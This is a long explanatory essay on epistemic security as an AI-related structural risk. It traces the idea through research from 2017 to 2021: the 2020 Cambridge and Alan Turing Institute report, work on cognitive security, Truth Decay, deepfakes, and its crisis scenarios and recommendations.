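# Epistemic security as an AI risk: the research of 2019 to 2021 and what became of it

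## What is epistemic security, and what makes it a structural risk?

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes that supply it with reliable information, so that people can agree on enough to act together. Threats to it include deliberate attacks on those processes, such as foreign propaganda campaigns, as well as honest mistakes and slow, unplanned losses of trust. Researchers in Cambridge set out the concept in a 2020 report with the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (a research agency of the Ministry of Defence). They treated it as a security issue and counted AI among the technologies that strain it.

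The Ebola epidemic that began in August 2018 in North Kivu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, shows how epistemic security can fail. The warnings were true, and by July 2019 the outbreak had 2,357 confirmed cases and 1,553 confirmed deaths. *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak* (Vinck, Pham and colleagues, 2019) reported a survey of 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo. About a quarter believed that the outbreak was not real, and fewer than a third trusted local authorities to represent their interest. People who lacked that trust, or who held false beliefs about the disease, were less likely to take precautions such as accepting a vaccine or going to a clinic, though a single survey cannot show that the disbelief caused the refusals. Most respondents accepted that Ebola was there, but that was not enough, because a few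 households that hide their sick can keep an infection going.

Estimates of the disbelieving minority vary with who was surveyed. *Social resistance drives persistent transmission of Ebola virus disease* (Claude, Underschultz and Hawkes, 2019) found that 12% of 630 people thought the disease was fabricated, in a sample that medical students recruited through their own social networks. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, which surveyed a wider area of the province, found 85% willing to take a vaccine, compared with 63% in the survey by Vinck and colleagues. These differences are a reason for some caution about the exact figures. None of these accounts involves AI, and the concept of epistemic security does not require it.

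### The definition and its four processes

Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin and four colleagues gave the standard definition in the 2020 report *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, which grew out of workshops on imaginary crises. On their definition, a society is epistemically secure if it can dependably fend off threats to four processes: producing reliable information, distributing it, acquiring it and assessing it. An epistemic threat is anything that damages one of those processes. The report calls those who do the damage on purpose "adversaries" and those who do it by mistake "blunderers". *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains that epistemic security matters in practice because people are less likely to act together if they share no belief about what a crisis is or whether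 a proposed response would work.

Production is the work of finding things out, through measurement, research, reporting and forecasting. False information can enter at this stage under an official's name without anyone lying. In Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, Laura Myers, who directs a public-safety centre at the University of Alabama, describes an emergency manager in Alabama who wanted people to take the risk to his county seriously after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast. He asked an AI chatbot for a graphic of where the high winds might strike and published the result, but the meteorology in it was wrong.

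Distribution can fail even when production has gone well. When a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off the Aleutian Islands, the US National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning for that area. Staff at Washington State's emergency agency saw the warning and set off sirens along their own coast, which the warning did not cover (Goldstein-Street, *WA Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*). Drivers jammed the roads to high ground. A council member in Ilwaco worried afterwards that residents would not trust the next siren, so one false alarm could damage people's response to warnings for years.

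A message can also go out and never properly arrive, which is a failure of acquisition. In Butembo a doctor complained to Claude and colleagues that outsiders in the Ebola response gave their messages in French or Lingala, when the local languages are Kiswahili and Kinande. Where language is no obstacle, volume may be. The Cambridge researchers point out that an abundance of information spreads attention thin, so that the essential item may not reach the people who need it. (Acquisition is the easiest of the four to overlook. The summary of the report in Cambridge's own repository leaves it out and lists only the other three.)

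Assessment is judging what to believe. In *Exploring epistemic security* (December 2022), Seger imagines a text message that warns of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest large city. The recipient has read for months about tension between nuclear powers and knows that many social media accounts are bots. They cannot tell whether the message is real, so it could be accurate, promptly sent and clearly read but still useless.

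Real failures usually involve more than one process. Before a mudslide killed 23 people in Montecito, California, the county told residents of a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left at once. Many thought the notice was optional, and others could not face a second evacuation within a month or so of a wildfire. The officials' wording was weak, and tired residents took it even less seriously. Addressing both problems would probably have saved more people than addressing only one.

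### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms overlap with epistemic security but differ in what they protect and from whom. Work against disinformation protects the public from people who spread falsehoods on purpose. International IDEA's *Designing Resilience*, a discussion paper from an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, broadly takes this approach. It calls for a more systemic response than any single agency can give, but it uses the terms information "threats" and "attacks". The Washington sirens involved no attacker, so a programme against disinformation would have had nothing to counter.

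Information integrity refers to the quality of the content that circulates in a society. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development, distinguishes this from the stability of the system by which the society knows things. In North Kivu, for example, official information was correct on the main point, that Ebola was present, but much of the public rejected it.

Cognitive security is closer to defence policy. Buzzell (2023), a philosophy doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, describes it as the use of state power against information threats and hostile activities. It protects a population from hostile outsiders or insiders. By contrast, no single institution protects epistemic security. Laboratories, courts, newsrooms and village nurses all maintain the processes it depends on, and a government that silences its own scientists threatens those processes.

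Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from intrusion and tampering. The emergency text in Seger's example might cross an unbreached network and arrive unaltered. A cybersecurity team would consider that a success even if no recipient believed the text.

The definition has been reworded since 2020. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), describes epistemic security as the resilience of a society's "social epistemic systems" to epistemic threats, including extreme polarisation and the loss of trust in experts. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, a report for the British think tank Demos, describes it as a collective ability to "yield and deal in" trustworthy information. Tech Policy Press' article on that report, *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security*, describes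 it in terms of protecting information ecosystems, supply chains and infrastructure. These versions differ in emphasis, and the 2020 one remains the most exact because it names the processes that can fail.

### Why agreement is not enough

People can agree on something false, so epistemic security is not the same as consensus. In late September 2026, police in Santa Ana, California, warned residents that a Gaboon viper, a highly venomous African snake, was loose in a neighbourhood. The police had relied on a photograph that a man showed them, which was AI-generated. Parents kept children indoors, and police and herpetologists searched a backyard. After about two days the police announced that there had been no snake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI image of deadly snake sent Santa Ana into panic* (2026).

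If the hoax had never come to light and everyone in the city had gone on believing in the viper, residents would have been united, obedient to their authorities and quick to act. They would not have been epistemically secure, because their shared belief came from a process that could not distinguish a real snake from an invented one. Trust in the police, which public health workers in North Kivu would have welcomed for themselves, helped the falsehood spread. Seger's 2022 article argues more generally that where falsehoods mix with truths, people must be able to tell fact from fiction and good sources from bad. Santa Ana did fairly well at this, since some residents doubted the story almost from the beginning and the police checked it and retracted it.

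The example also shows a weakness in the definition, which depends heavily on the word "reliable". Somebody has to judge what is reliable, and officials are sometimes wrong or self-interested. The Cambridge researchers accept that such judgements need the views of many communities. GFMD recommends independent oversight and expiry dates for new powers, because governments can misuse the language of security. Neither suggestion settles who decides in a dispute, but they rule out the reading that a society is secure whenever the public believes the authorities.

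### Misuse, accident and structure

The idea of a structural risk comes from a separate line of work. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (February 2019), two researchers connected with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, observed that analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, and accident risk is harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They argue that both perspectives tend to focus on the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong, which is only the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer.

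Their example is the railway. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced European states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so helped cause a war that arose largely from defensive moves and uncertainty. Historians still dispute this reading. If it is right, railways made a catastrophe more likely by changing the situation in which ministers and generals had to decide, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

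Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a test for whether a risk is structural. They imagine that one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, had behaved differently. If harm would then have been much less likely, the misuse or accident perspective is useful for identifying what to fix. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the problem is in the structure, meaning the incentives and environment in which everyone acts. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

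AI and structure can each change the other. AI-improved data collection might let one state track another's hidden missiles. Fear of losing those missiles could push the second state to strike early in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive and perhaps with no AI system involved in the fighting. Structure shaped AI in 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a person although its sensors had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors while the unit's future was in doubt. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same competitive pressure.

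Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss epistemic security. Their article mentions deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, audio or images) as an example of misuse, for political disruption or automated phishing. They come closest to the subject in a list of questions to ask about any technology, which includes whether the technology leads to greater uncertainty or misunderstanding. Others later connected epistemic security to structural risk, and one can check that connection by applying the test to three kinds of damage to public knowledge.

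In April 2026 police in Florida arrested a man who had shown a sheriff's deputy an AI-generated video of people breaking into the deputy's patrol car. The deputy checked the store's surveillance footage and found that no one had touched the car. This is misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's classification, because the harm would not have occurred without the forger. Forgery in general is better classed as a structural risk. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that American police forces receive more and more manipulated or invented evidence. Arresting one hoaxer does little to reduce this and nothing to remove the doubt it creates about genuine recordings. Seger notes that politicians have already benefited from such doubt, as when claims that a video was faked helped to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

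If a social media company changes the program that ranks its posts and a programming error makes it promote false medical advice, that is an accident. One team can find and fix the error, which reduces the risk. But a program can also promote falsehoods while working as intended, if it is designed to hold people's attention and lurid falsehoods do that well. If only one company changes such a program, users and advertisers may move to rivals that haven't, and the public will see about as much false content as before. The Cambridge researchers describe this kind of pressure in their account of an attention economy, where suppliers of information trade off truth against attracting attention. As in the Uber case, competition shapes the design. How much one company's reform would help is an empirical question, and reform by a dominant platform might help quite a lot.

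**A general loss of trust.** This is the test's clearest structural result. The people whom Claude and colleagues interviewed in eastern Congo complained of rigid treatment that one doctor called herd medicine, burials that kept families from seeing their dead, and foreigners who seemed to be there for the money. Richardson (2019), in *On the coloniality of global public health*, goes further back. He objects that Vinck and colleagues treat mistrust as the starting point, though he does not dispute their figures. He cites research on French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness, which forced people to undergo lumbar punctures and gave them an arsenic compound that left a fifth of patients blind. In the five former colonies studied, greater exposure to those campaigns is associated with lower trust in medicine today, and Richardson thinks it likely that Belgian rule had a similar effect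 in Congo. No rumour-monger or aid agency could have undone that history by behaving better in 2018. Claude and colleagues similarly concluded that short-lived efforts aimed only at the epidemic might not change such attitudes.

When AI contributes to a loss of this kind, it is one of several causes, and the others would remain without it. After the Maui wildfires of 2023, thousands of people shared claims that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* lists generative AI alongside platforms that have given up fact-checking, politicians who distort disasters and public agencies that are short of staff.

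Only some of the risks that epistemic security covers are structural. The concept also includes forgery and programming errors, which ordinary policing and engineering may be enough to handle. The structural risks are those that would remain even if the forgers were caught and the software worked.

### Do the three categories hold?

The examples above arguably fit more than one category, and critics have made much the same objection to the scheme as a whole. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, attacks the older pair of terms. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) He argues that calling a disaster an accident suggests nobody could have foreseen it, when the developers may have known the danger and gone ahead under pressure. By that standard, the harm from a company's ranking program that spreads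 falsehoods is no longer an accident once the staff know what the program does.

In response to his post, Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some way of distinguishing catastrophes that an AI system's makers wanted from those they did not. Rohin Shah pointed out that people do blame Boeing for the accidents of its 737 MAX airliner, whereas "structural" sounds as if no one did anything wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still thought structural risk was often the better description of reality. Shah's worry also applies to public knowledge, because a phrase like "declining trust" can obscure who gave people reason for distrust. Richardson made a similar complaint about the Ebola research.

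*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, already contained the best answer to the blurring. It treats structure first of all as a perspective on causes, and holds that a single event can have causes of all three kinds. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but we can ask how much the structural causes matter in a given case and how much good it would do to change people's incentives. The erosion of epistemic security is one of the post's examples. Language models make mass misinformation cheaper to produce, which tempts bad actors to produce it. Online information then becomes harder to trust, and a joint response to a global crisis becomes harder to organise. The post classes this as a "non-AI" risk that AI partly causes, and notes that it requires some ill intent as well as a structural cause.

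The post's author later went further in the comments, writing that the labels mostly add confusion, because when things go wrong the reason can be malice, incompetence, incentives or, often, a complicated mixture. That seems right, but it barely weakens the argument about epistemic security. One can still test a single cause at a time by removing the forger, then fixing the ranking program, and seeing how much of the danger is left.

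## Where did the idea come from before the 2020 report?

American defence researchers were describing the manipulation of public belief as a security problem some years before the first Cambridge workshop on epistemic security. Others in the United States were studying a slower decline in the standing of facts. Researchers on AI risk came to the subject because they worried about what malicious people could do with machine learning. Some of them helped write the 2020 report, so its connection to their work is documented. The report also resembles the American work, but it is harder to show that the American work influenced it.

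### Cognitive security

In April 2017, Rand Waltzman, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation (a non-profit American policy research organisation), told a Senate subcommittee that cybersecurity would not protect people from mass manipulation. He wanted a separate field, "cognitive security", to deal with attacks on what people believe.

His testimony, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-426*, explains the difference using two kinds of denial-of-service attack. In the ordinary kind, someone sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working. The other kind occurred in Russia in December 2011, when opponents of the government were organising a demonstration through a Twitter hashtag. Government supporters flooded the hashtag with ten automatically generated junk tweets a second. Twitter kept working, and the company did not intervene because the posts broke none of its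 rules. But the flood overwhelmed the people who needed the instructions, and the operation collapsed. Under the 2020 definition, this was an attack on acquisition.

Some of the other attacks Waltzman described needed no technical skill. In September 2013, during clashes between Hindus and Muslims in India, someone posted a video of a mob beating two men to death. The caption identified the victims as Hindus and the mob as Muslims, although the killings had not happened in India. It took 13,000 troops to put down the violence that followed. Waltzman argued that such attacks succeed when the attackers correctly judge what an audience already fears and is therefore ready to believe.

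In another of his examples, American soldiers had their own footage that could disprove a false story, but it did not help them. In March 2006 a special forces battalion in Iraq fought a militia's death squad and freed a hostage. Within an hour, other militiamen had returned, arranged their dead to look like men killed at prayer, and published the pictures. The army took almost three days to give its side, and an investigation then kept the battalion out of action for 30 days.

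All these cases involve an adversary, and Waltzman planned for adversaries. To change a population's mind, he said, one would divide it into communities, find out who in each is susceptible to which messages, learn how ideas travel there, then push a suitable story and adjust it as people react. He said the technology to do this on a large scale already existed. It could not yet apply the psychology of persuasion automatically, but he expected that to come next. This part of his testimony is the closest to the later concern about AI.

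Waltzman proposed a non-profit centre for cognitive security, which would develop defences, train people and issue alerts about influence campaigns. The US government would pay for its first five years. He recognised that the public might not trust a government-funded body to tell them who was manipulating them, so he suggested private foundations and international organisations as alternative funders.

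Another witness, Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, also focused on Russia. But he asked American politicians and officials to regain their constituents' trust by communicating accurately, which would be worth doing even if Russia stopped.

### Truth Decay

Two of Waltzman's colleagues, Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich, were approaching the problem without focusing on an attacker. They were already using the phrase "Truth Decay" in an interview that RAND (2017) published a month after the hearing. They compared the present with the 1890s, when sensational newspapers were published that are sometimes partly blamed for the Spanish-American War, and with the Vietnam War, when people in government told the public untruths and both supporters and opponents of the war spread disinformation.

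In *Truth Decay*, Kavanagh and Rich (2018) define the title phrase as four related trends in American public life: people disagree more about facts and the interpretation of data, the line between opinion and fact is blurring, opinion and personal experience are gaining in volume and influence over fact, and trust in formerly respected sources is falling. The causes they examine are biases in human thinking, changes in the information system such as social media and 24-hour news, schools with too little time to teach critical thinking, and polarisation.

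In this account, foreign governments are only one of several groups that amplify the trends, along with the media, research organisations and domestic politicians. Most of Truth Decay is structural by the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe later proposed, because the biases, overloaded schools and polarisation would remain even if every foreign propagandist stopped work. Kavanagh and Rich also argue that the consequences of Truth Decay can strengthen its trends and causes. Political paralysis, for example, could give people another reason to distrust the institutions that have stalled.

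*Truth Decay* looked for the same trends in the 1890s, the 1920s and the 1960s to check whether any were new. Opinion had blurred with fact and grown in influence before. Trust in institutions had also fallen, though less severely. Only the growing disagreement about facts seemed to have no precedent. That finding is the least secure, since regular opinion polling began in the 1930s and a similar disagreement in the 1890s might have left little trace.

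*Truth Decay* studies one country, and AI is not among the main causes it identifies. The harms it emphasises are political paralysis, the erosion of civil discourse, people's withdrawal from civic life and uncertainty about national policy. Kavanagh and Rich do not present these harms as a danger to civilisation.

### Information warfare as an existential threat

Herbert Lin, a researcher on cyber policy at Stanford University, did make that claim. In *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, Lin and Kerr (2017) start from the observation that the United States has no equal in conventional military power, so its adversaries look for other ways to fight. In a Stanford talk summarised in CISAC's *Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and the End of the Enlightenment*, Lin treated information warfare as a hostile activity that falls short of war in the legal sense. The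 defences then available promised a modest effect. Without better ones, he argued, public debate in free societies would lose its grounding in reason and objective reality.

Lin (2019) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the corruption of the information ecosystem multiplies the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change, and that information warfare has also become an existential threat "in its own right". The first claim requires only that misinformed societies handle those other dangers worse. The second is stronger, because the "global information dystopia" that Lin fears would have to be a catastrophe even without nuclear war or severe climate change.

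GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* called the stronger claim startling. Others preferred the weaker one. A text on the website of MAHB, a Stanford-based network concerned with threats to civilisation, counts nuclear war and climate change as the two existential dangers and information warfare as a "threat multiplier" that undercuts society's ability to respond. Lin still used the word "existential" when he testified to a House subcommittee in April 2021, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021) reports him as speaking of a threat to American society and democracy, rather than to civilisation around the world. The same word therefore covers claims of very different size, since a country can lose its democracy without humanity losing its future.

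Lin's work belongs mostly with Waltzman's, because it is about warfare, which requires an enemy. But the result he fears is a public that no longer reasons from a shared reality, a condition that could outlast the campaign that produced it.

### Political security and the AI risk researchers

The people behind the 2020 report overlap most clearly with those who worked on malicious uses of AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by 26 authors from 14 institutions, grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. Shahar Avin was one of its lead authors, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Cambridge centre, spoke for it in public. Both later co-wrote the 2020 report on epistemic security.

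The 2018 group divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. Cussins (2018) explains in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* that political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and deception using manipulated video. The group considered only technologies that existed or were likely within five years. They argued that AI makes attacks easier to carry out on a large scale, and that it can make attackers more anonymous and distant from their victims, which may lower the barrier to doing harm. To address the political threats, they suggested measures for media platforms, including certifying that images and videos are authentic and detecting fake news.

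The title limits the subject to malice, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described it as "deliberate harm", so honest mistakes and ranking programs that reward falsehood would fall outside it. But the authors had already treated AI and the manipulation of the public together as a matter of security, and they recommended learning from computer security methods, including red-teaming (exploring a system from the adversary's side). The 2020 study applied red-teaming to public information.

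Avin presented the findings in a talk, *Near-term AI security risks and what to do about them*, just before the report came out. He also briefed the UK Cabinet Office, the Dutch Embassy and an American national laboratory on the findings during 2018.

In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2018), who led the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, names four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong values, and the gradual loss of human values under competition. Manipulation is part of the first. Dafoe feared that AI systems for lie detection, social manipulation and surveillance could shift power from the public to elites, and above all to leaders, until even democracies were vulnerable. The manipulator may therefore be the state itself, which Waltzman had seen as defending its citizens from manipulators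 abroad.

He also had a reason to look beyond malice, because he treated the catastrophic risks as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible for them. A company or government can cause such a harm while pursuing an ordinary advantage. Dafoe's slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, reflect the same idea. They list "influence" among the domestic political challenges from AI and note that competition makes many such challenges worse. Another slide lists lessons from the history of international control over powerful technologies, including "terrible epistemics, especially given secrecy". The slides don't argue the case, but the remark suggests that decision-makers can end up poorly informed without any propagandist being involved.

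### Fakes and the liar's dividend

Work on synthetic media (images, sound, video or text that a computer generates or alters) added a mechanism that fits neither the picture of attack nor that of decay. The American legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called it the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught in a genuine recording can dismiss it as a fake. The liar needs no technical skill and doesn't have to make anything. The Malaysian minister whom Seger mentions may have benefited from this.

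The size of the dividend depends on how much the audience already trusts recordings in general. A denial will persuade few viewers if they think that one damaging video in a hundred is fake, but it may create enough doubt to save a career if they think that one in three is. As Chesney and Citron saw, warnings about deepfakes therefore also help liars, because the better the public learns that recordings can be fake, the more plausible it becomes to deny a real one. Each denial is deliberate, but it works because of a general change in what people accept as good evidence.

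Aviv Ovadya, an American technologist, had been warning that people who come across too many fakes may stop trying to find out what is true, a state he called "reality apathy". This could do harm even if they believed nothing false, because in an emergency a public that ignores every message is about as hard to warn as one that believes the wrong message.

In 2019 Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, wrote *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, about how machine learning researchers should release work that others could use for forgery. The two also wrote a paper on the tension between openness and prudence in AI research. Publishing a method lets others test it and build detectors for it, but also gives it to forgers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that works closely with Avin's, lists both papers in the same strand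 of research as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the 2020 report.

The question of release became urgent in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly fluent text. The company held back the largest version for fear that people would use it for purposes such as fake news, then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and made it harder for outsiders to check its claims. Its defenders thought researchers should practise caution before they built something more dangerous. Cambridge researchers took part in the wider discussion, and one of them, Haydn Belfield, contributed to two reports in 2019 on norms for publication and release.

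The GPT-2 debate drew attention to the possibility that AI would make written propaganda cheap. It also made the problem look smaller than it had in *Truth Decay*, because the debate was about when one company should release one model. *Truth Decay* had described a loss of trust in newspapers, which OpenAI could not have restored by withholding GPT-2.

### The workshops of 2018 and 2019

The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held workshops between May 2017 and July 2018 on subjects such as decision theory, climate ethics, nuclear accidents and societal collapse, but none on epistemic security. Avin led the first Epistemic Security Workshop in October 2018, which began a series that CSER organised with the Alan Turing Institute. CSER described its subject as the changing threat from information campaigns and propaganda, given current and expected advances in machine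 learning. Two more workshops on it followed in November 2018 and January 2019, according to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019).

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which became a partner in the 2020 report, was probably involved from the start. CSER said its five workshops of mid to late 2018 had helped it to build partnerships, and gave five examples: the government of Singapore, the defence laboratory, Munich University, nuclear experts and MIT. Four of these partners match the other workshops on the list, which were a series in Singapore, a meeting in Munich, one on the cybersecurity of nuclear weapons and one that opened a joint programme with an MIT laboratory. This leaves the defence laboratory as the likely match for the Epistemic Security Workshop, though CSER does not state the connection and it is inferred only from comparing the two lists.

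The record is sparse after January 2019. CSER counted ten expert workshops between April and September of that year, on AI, climate change, biosecurity and managing catastrophic risks, but listed none on epistemic security. Its researchers did spend a day with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the UK government's advisory body on AI, on topics that included misinformation and online targeting. On 7 October 2019 Avin updated his colleagues on epistemic security and three of his other projects at one of CSER's weekly work-in-progress meetings. So the project was still under way a year after the first workshop, though the centre's activity reports do not show how far it had got.

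They also don't name anyone who attended, apart from Avin as leader. When the 2020 report came out, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, had taken part in the earlier series, but did not say which workshops Drexler attended or what he contributed. Ó hÉigeartaigh also recalled that the Cambridge group had discussed some of the ideas with the Center for the Governance of AI.

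That second recollection matters more for the history of the concept, because Dafoe and Zwetsloot worked on structural risk in that circle and published their article in February 2019, a month after the third workshop. The Cambridge group may have got its interest in unplanned damage from them, but Ó hÉigeartaigh gave neither a date for the discussions nor the names of those involved. The Cambridge group could also have influenced them, or the two groups could have reached similar views separately.

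### The history of the term

The title of the October 2018 workshop is the earliest use of "epistemic security" in CSER's activity reports. Avin and his colleagues may not have invented the term. "Epistemic" is an ordinary word in philosophy for anything that concerns knowledge, and somebody may well have combined it with "security" before. The related term "cognitive security" dates from at least September 2015, when Waltzman wrote a proposal for a Center for Cognitive Security that he later quoted at length in his Senate testimony.

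The Cambridge researchers seem to have widened their use of their term. In 2018 and early 2019, CSER described the workshops only in terms of information campaigns and propaganda, a focus consistent with Waltzman's work and with the political security part of the malicious use report. By October 2020, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* included "internal vulnerabilities" alongside external threats, and its definition could cover honest mistakes. CSER's early descriptions were only about a sentence each, written for a management board, and the discussions themselves may have been broader from the start. Its publications suggest, though, that the project began with deliberate attacks and that its researchers added blunderers and changed conditions later.

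## What did the Cambridge and Alan Turing Institute study do, and what did it recommend?

The 112-page report from the workshops, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, appeared on 14 October 2020, although CSER had expected to release the papers from its 2018 workshops during 2019. By October 2020, readers had seen months of false cures and contradictory advice about COVID-19, and the American presidential election was less than three weeks away.

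Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin, Gavin Pearson, Mark Briers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helena Bacon wrote the study. Seger was then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at CSER. Pearson came from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and Briers directed the Turing Institute's defence and security programme. CSER describes the study as a collaboration between the three institutions and does not mention an outside body that commissioned it. Staff from CSER and Dstl organised the workshops that produced the scenarios. The Turing Institute, which had helped to organise the workshop series from 2018, published the study.

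The participants were professionals with an interest in misinformation, information technology or crisis response. CSER calls them a diverse group, but does not mention any members of the general public. It also doesn't say when the scenarios were created. If they come from the workshops of October 2018 to January 2019, the participants imagined a global health crisis about a year before a real one. But the report came out during the real crisis, so it can't count as a forecast.

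### How the workshops worked

Each exercise began with an imaginary crisis because, according to CSER, the weaknesses in a society's information are hard to see in calm times. Washington State's tsunami sirens, for example, probably looked dependable until staff had to interpret a warning about another place.

The organisers and participants wrote the scenarios together and then analysed each one. They listed the people and organisations with a stake in it, and looked for weak points in how those groups would produce and exchange information. They drew the result as a diagram, which the report calls a systems map. They also red-teamed the system by considering how an adversary might interfere with it. They waited until after this analysis to discuss what a government or anyone else could do in response.

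It makes sense to leave the remedies until last, because a press officer asked about misinformation will tend to suggest better press work, and an engineer will tend to suggest better software. Drawing the whole system first gives both a chance to notice a problem that neither profession can fix. The think tank Demos and a research centre at the Turing Institute found the method useful enough to run similar workshops in 2025.

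### The six scenarios

The scenarios were a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake news campaign, an economic collapse, a xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction presented as truth. Real events resembling these scenarios show that information can fail in very different ways.

In a character assassination, the falsehood is about one person, and an accurate correction can arrive after the resignation or the election. In an economic collapse, a false belief can come true because people act on it. In June 2014 anonymous senders told Bulgarians by email and text message that their savings were not safe, and customers withdrew about 800 million lev from First Investment Bank in a single day. The bank survived with state support. Without that support, the rumour that it was about to fail might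 have come true. A fact-checker could have done little to help, since the depositors needed a guarantee that they would get their money back.

The state fake news campaign is the scenario closest to the attacks that Waltzman described to the US Senate. The ethnic cleansing scenario raises a harder problem for a report meant to advise governments, because the government may be the attacker. In August 2018, UN investigators called for the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's armed forces to be prosecuted for genocide against the Rohingya minority, and Facebook removed his account. Myanmar's generals could have misused advice on how to detect and suppress dangerous information.

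Epistemic babble, which has no single event at its centre, might result from a propaganda campaign or develop slowly without anyone intending it. It would make every other crisis on the list harder to handle. It resembles the "reality apathy" that Ovadya feared, though people in a state of babble might still be trying hard to find out what is true.

### Mapping a health crisis

CSER published the map of the global health crisis as its example of the method. The map shows adversaries in red, responders trying to contain the crisis in blue, the general public and other affected groups in green, and places where someone could intervene in yellow. It traces how adversaries and responders affect each other's actions and how both influence everyone else. Analysts look for weaknesses among the adversaries that offer opportunities to disrupt an attack, and for weaknesses among the responders that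 need repair.

The Ebola outbreak in North Kivu can illustrate how a map of this kind works, though it was not one of the workshop scenarios. The responders were the health ministry, the World Health Organization, foreign medical charities, vaccinators and local nurses. The affected groups were patients, their families, the bereaved and the other residents of Beni and Butembo. The adversaries would include the armed men who attacked treatment centres in Katwa and Butembo in February 2019, and local politicians who told people that the disease was a plot against them.

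A planner who mapped the state's other activities as well as the adversaries would see a source of distrust that guards at the treatment centres and rebuttals of the politicians would not address. In December 2018 the national electoral commission called off voting in the presidential election in Beni and Butembo, both opposition strongholds, citing Ebola and insecurity, while the rest of the country voted. Residents who already suspected that the government had invented the disease could now point to something the government gained from it, and health workers who had no part in the decision still had to go door to door afterwards.

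The guards also had a drawback. In March 2019 Joanne Liu, then international president of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, said that using police to force people to comply with health measures was unethical and counterproductive. Soldiers outside a clinic may keep gunmen away but also frighten off patients. On a map, the planner would draw one line from the guards to the attackers and another from the guards to the families, and then have to judge which effect was larger.

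Most of the yellow marks on this map would go beside the responders. Several steps would not have required anyone to find or silence a propagandist. Nurses whom families already knew could have given the messages in the local languages, burial teams could have let relatives see their dead, and the electoral commission could have looked for a safe way to hold the vote.

The colours represent deliberate attacks better than mistakes. The electoral commission seriously damaged public trust, but as an arm of the state it would probably be blue. So would a health official who gives wrong advice in good faith. An analyst can record such mistakes as weaknesses among the responders, but someone glancing at the finished map will probably look for danger only in the red parts.

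### The seven recommendations

The researchers wrote for governments and other "guardians" of reliable information. Most of their seven recommendations are for new methods, research or expertise, and the researchers mention specific laws and schemes only as examples of possible methods.

The study's first recommendation is to deter the spread of unsupported, fabricated or false information. CSER's two examples are penalties for people who knowingly spread falsehoods and fines for information organisations that don't do a minimum of fact-checking. The penalties apply to adversaries, while the fines could also apply to blunderers, such as an honest newspaper that had been careless. CSER's summary mentions only adversaries, but the full recommendation covers both groups, so the fines fit it better than they fit the summary.

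The second recommendation is to help people recognise trustworthy sources. For instance, an organisation or platform might be certified as an "epistemically responsible" source if it had done everything feasible to distribute true and well-founded information. Certification would depend on effort, so an outlet could earn it and still publish a mistake. The Alabama emergency manager in Grist's report, who published a chatbot's weather graphic, would presumably have failed because he could have asked a meteorologist.

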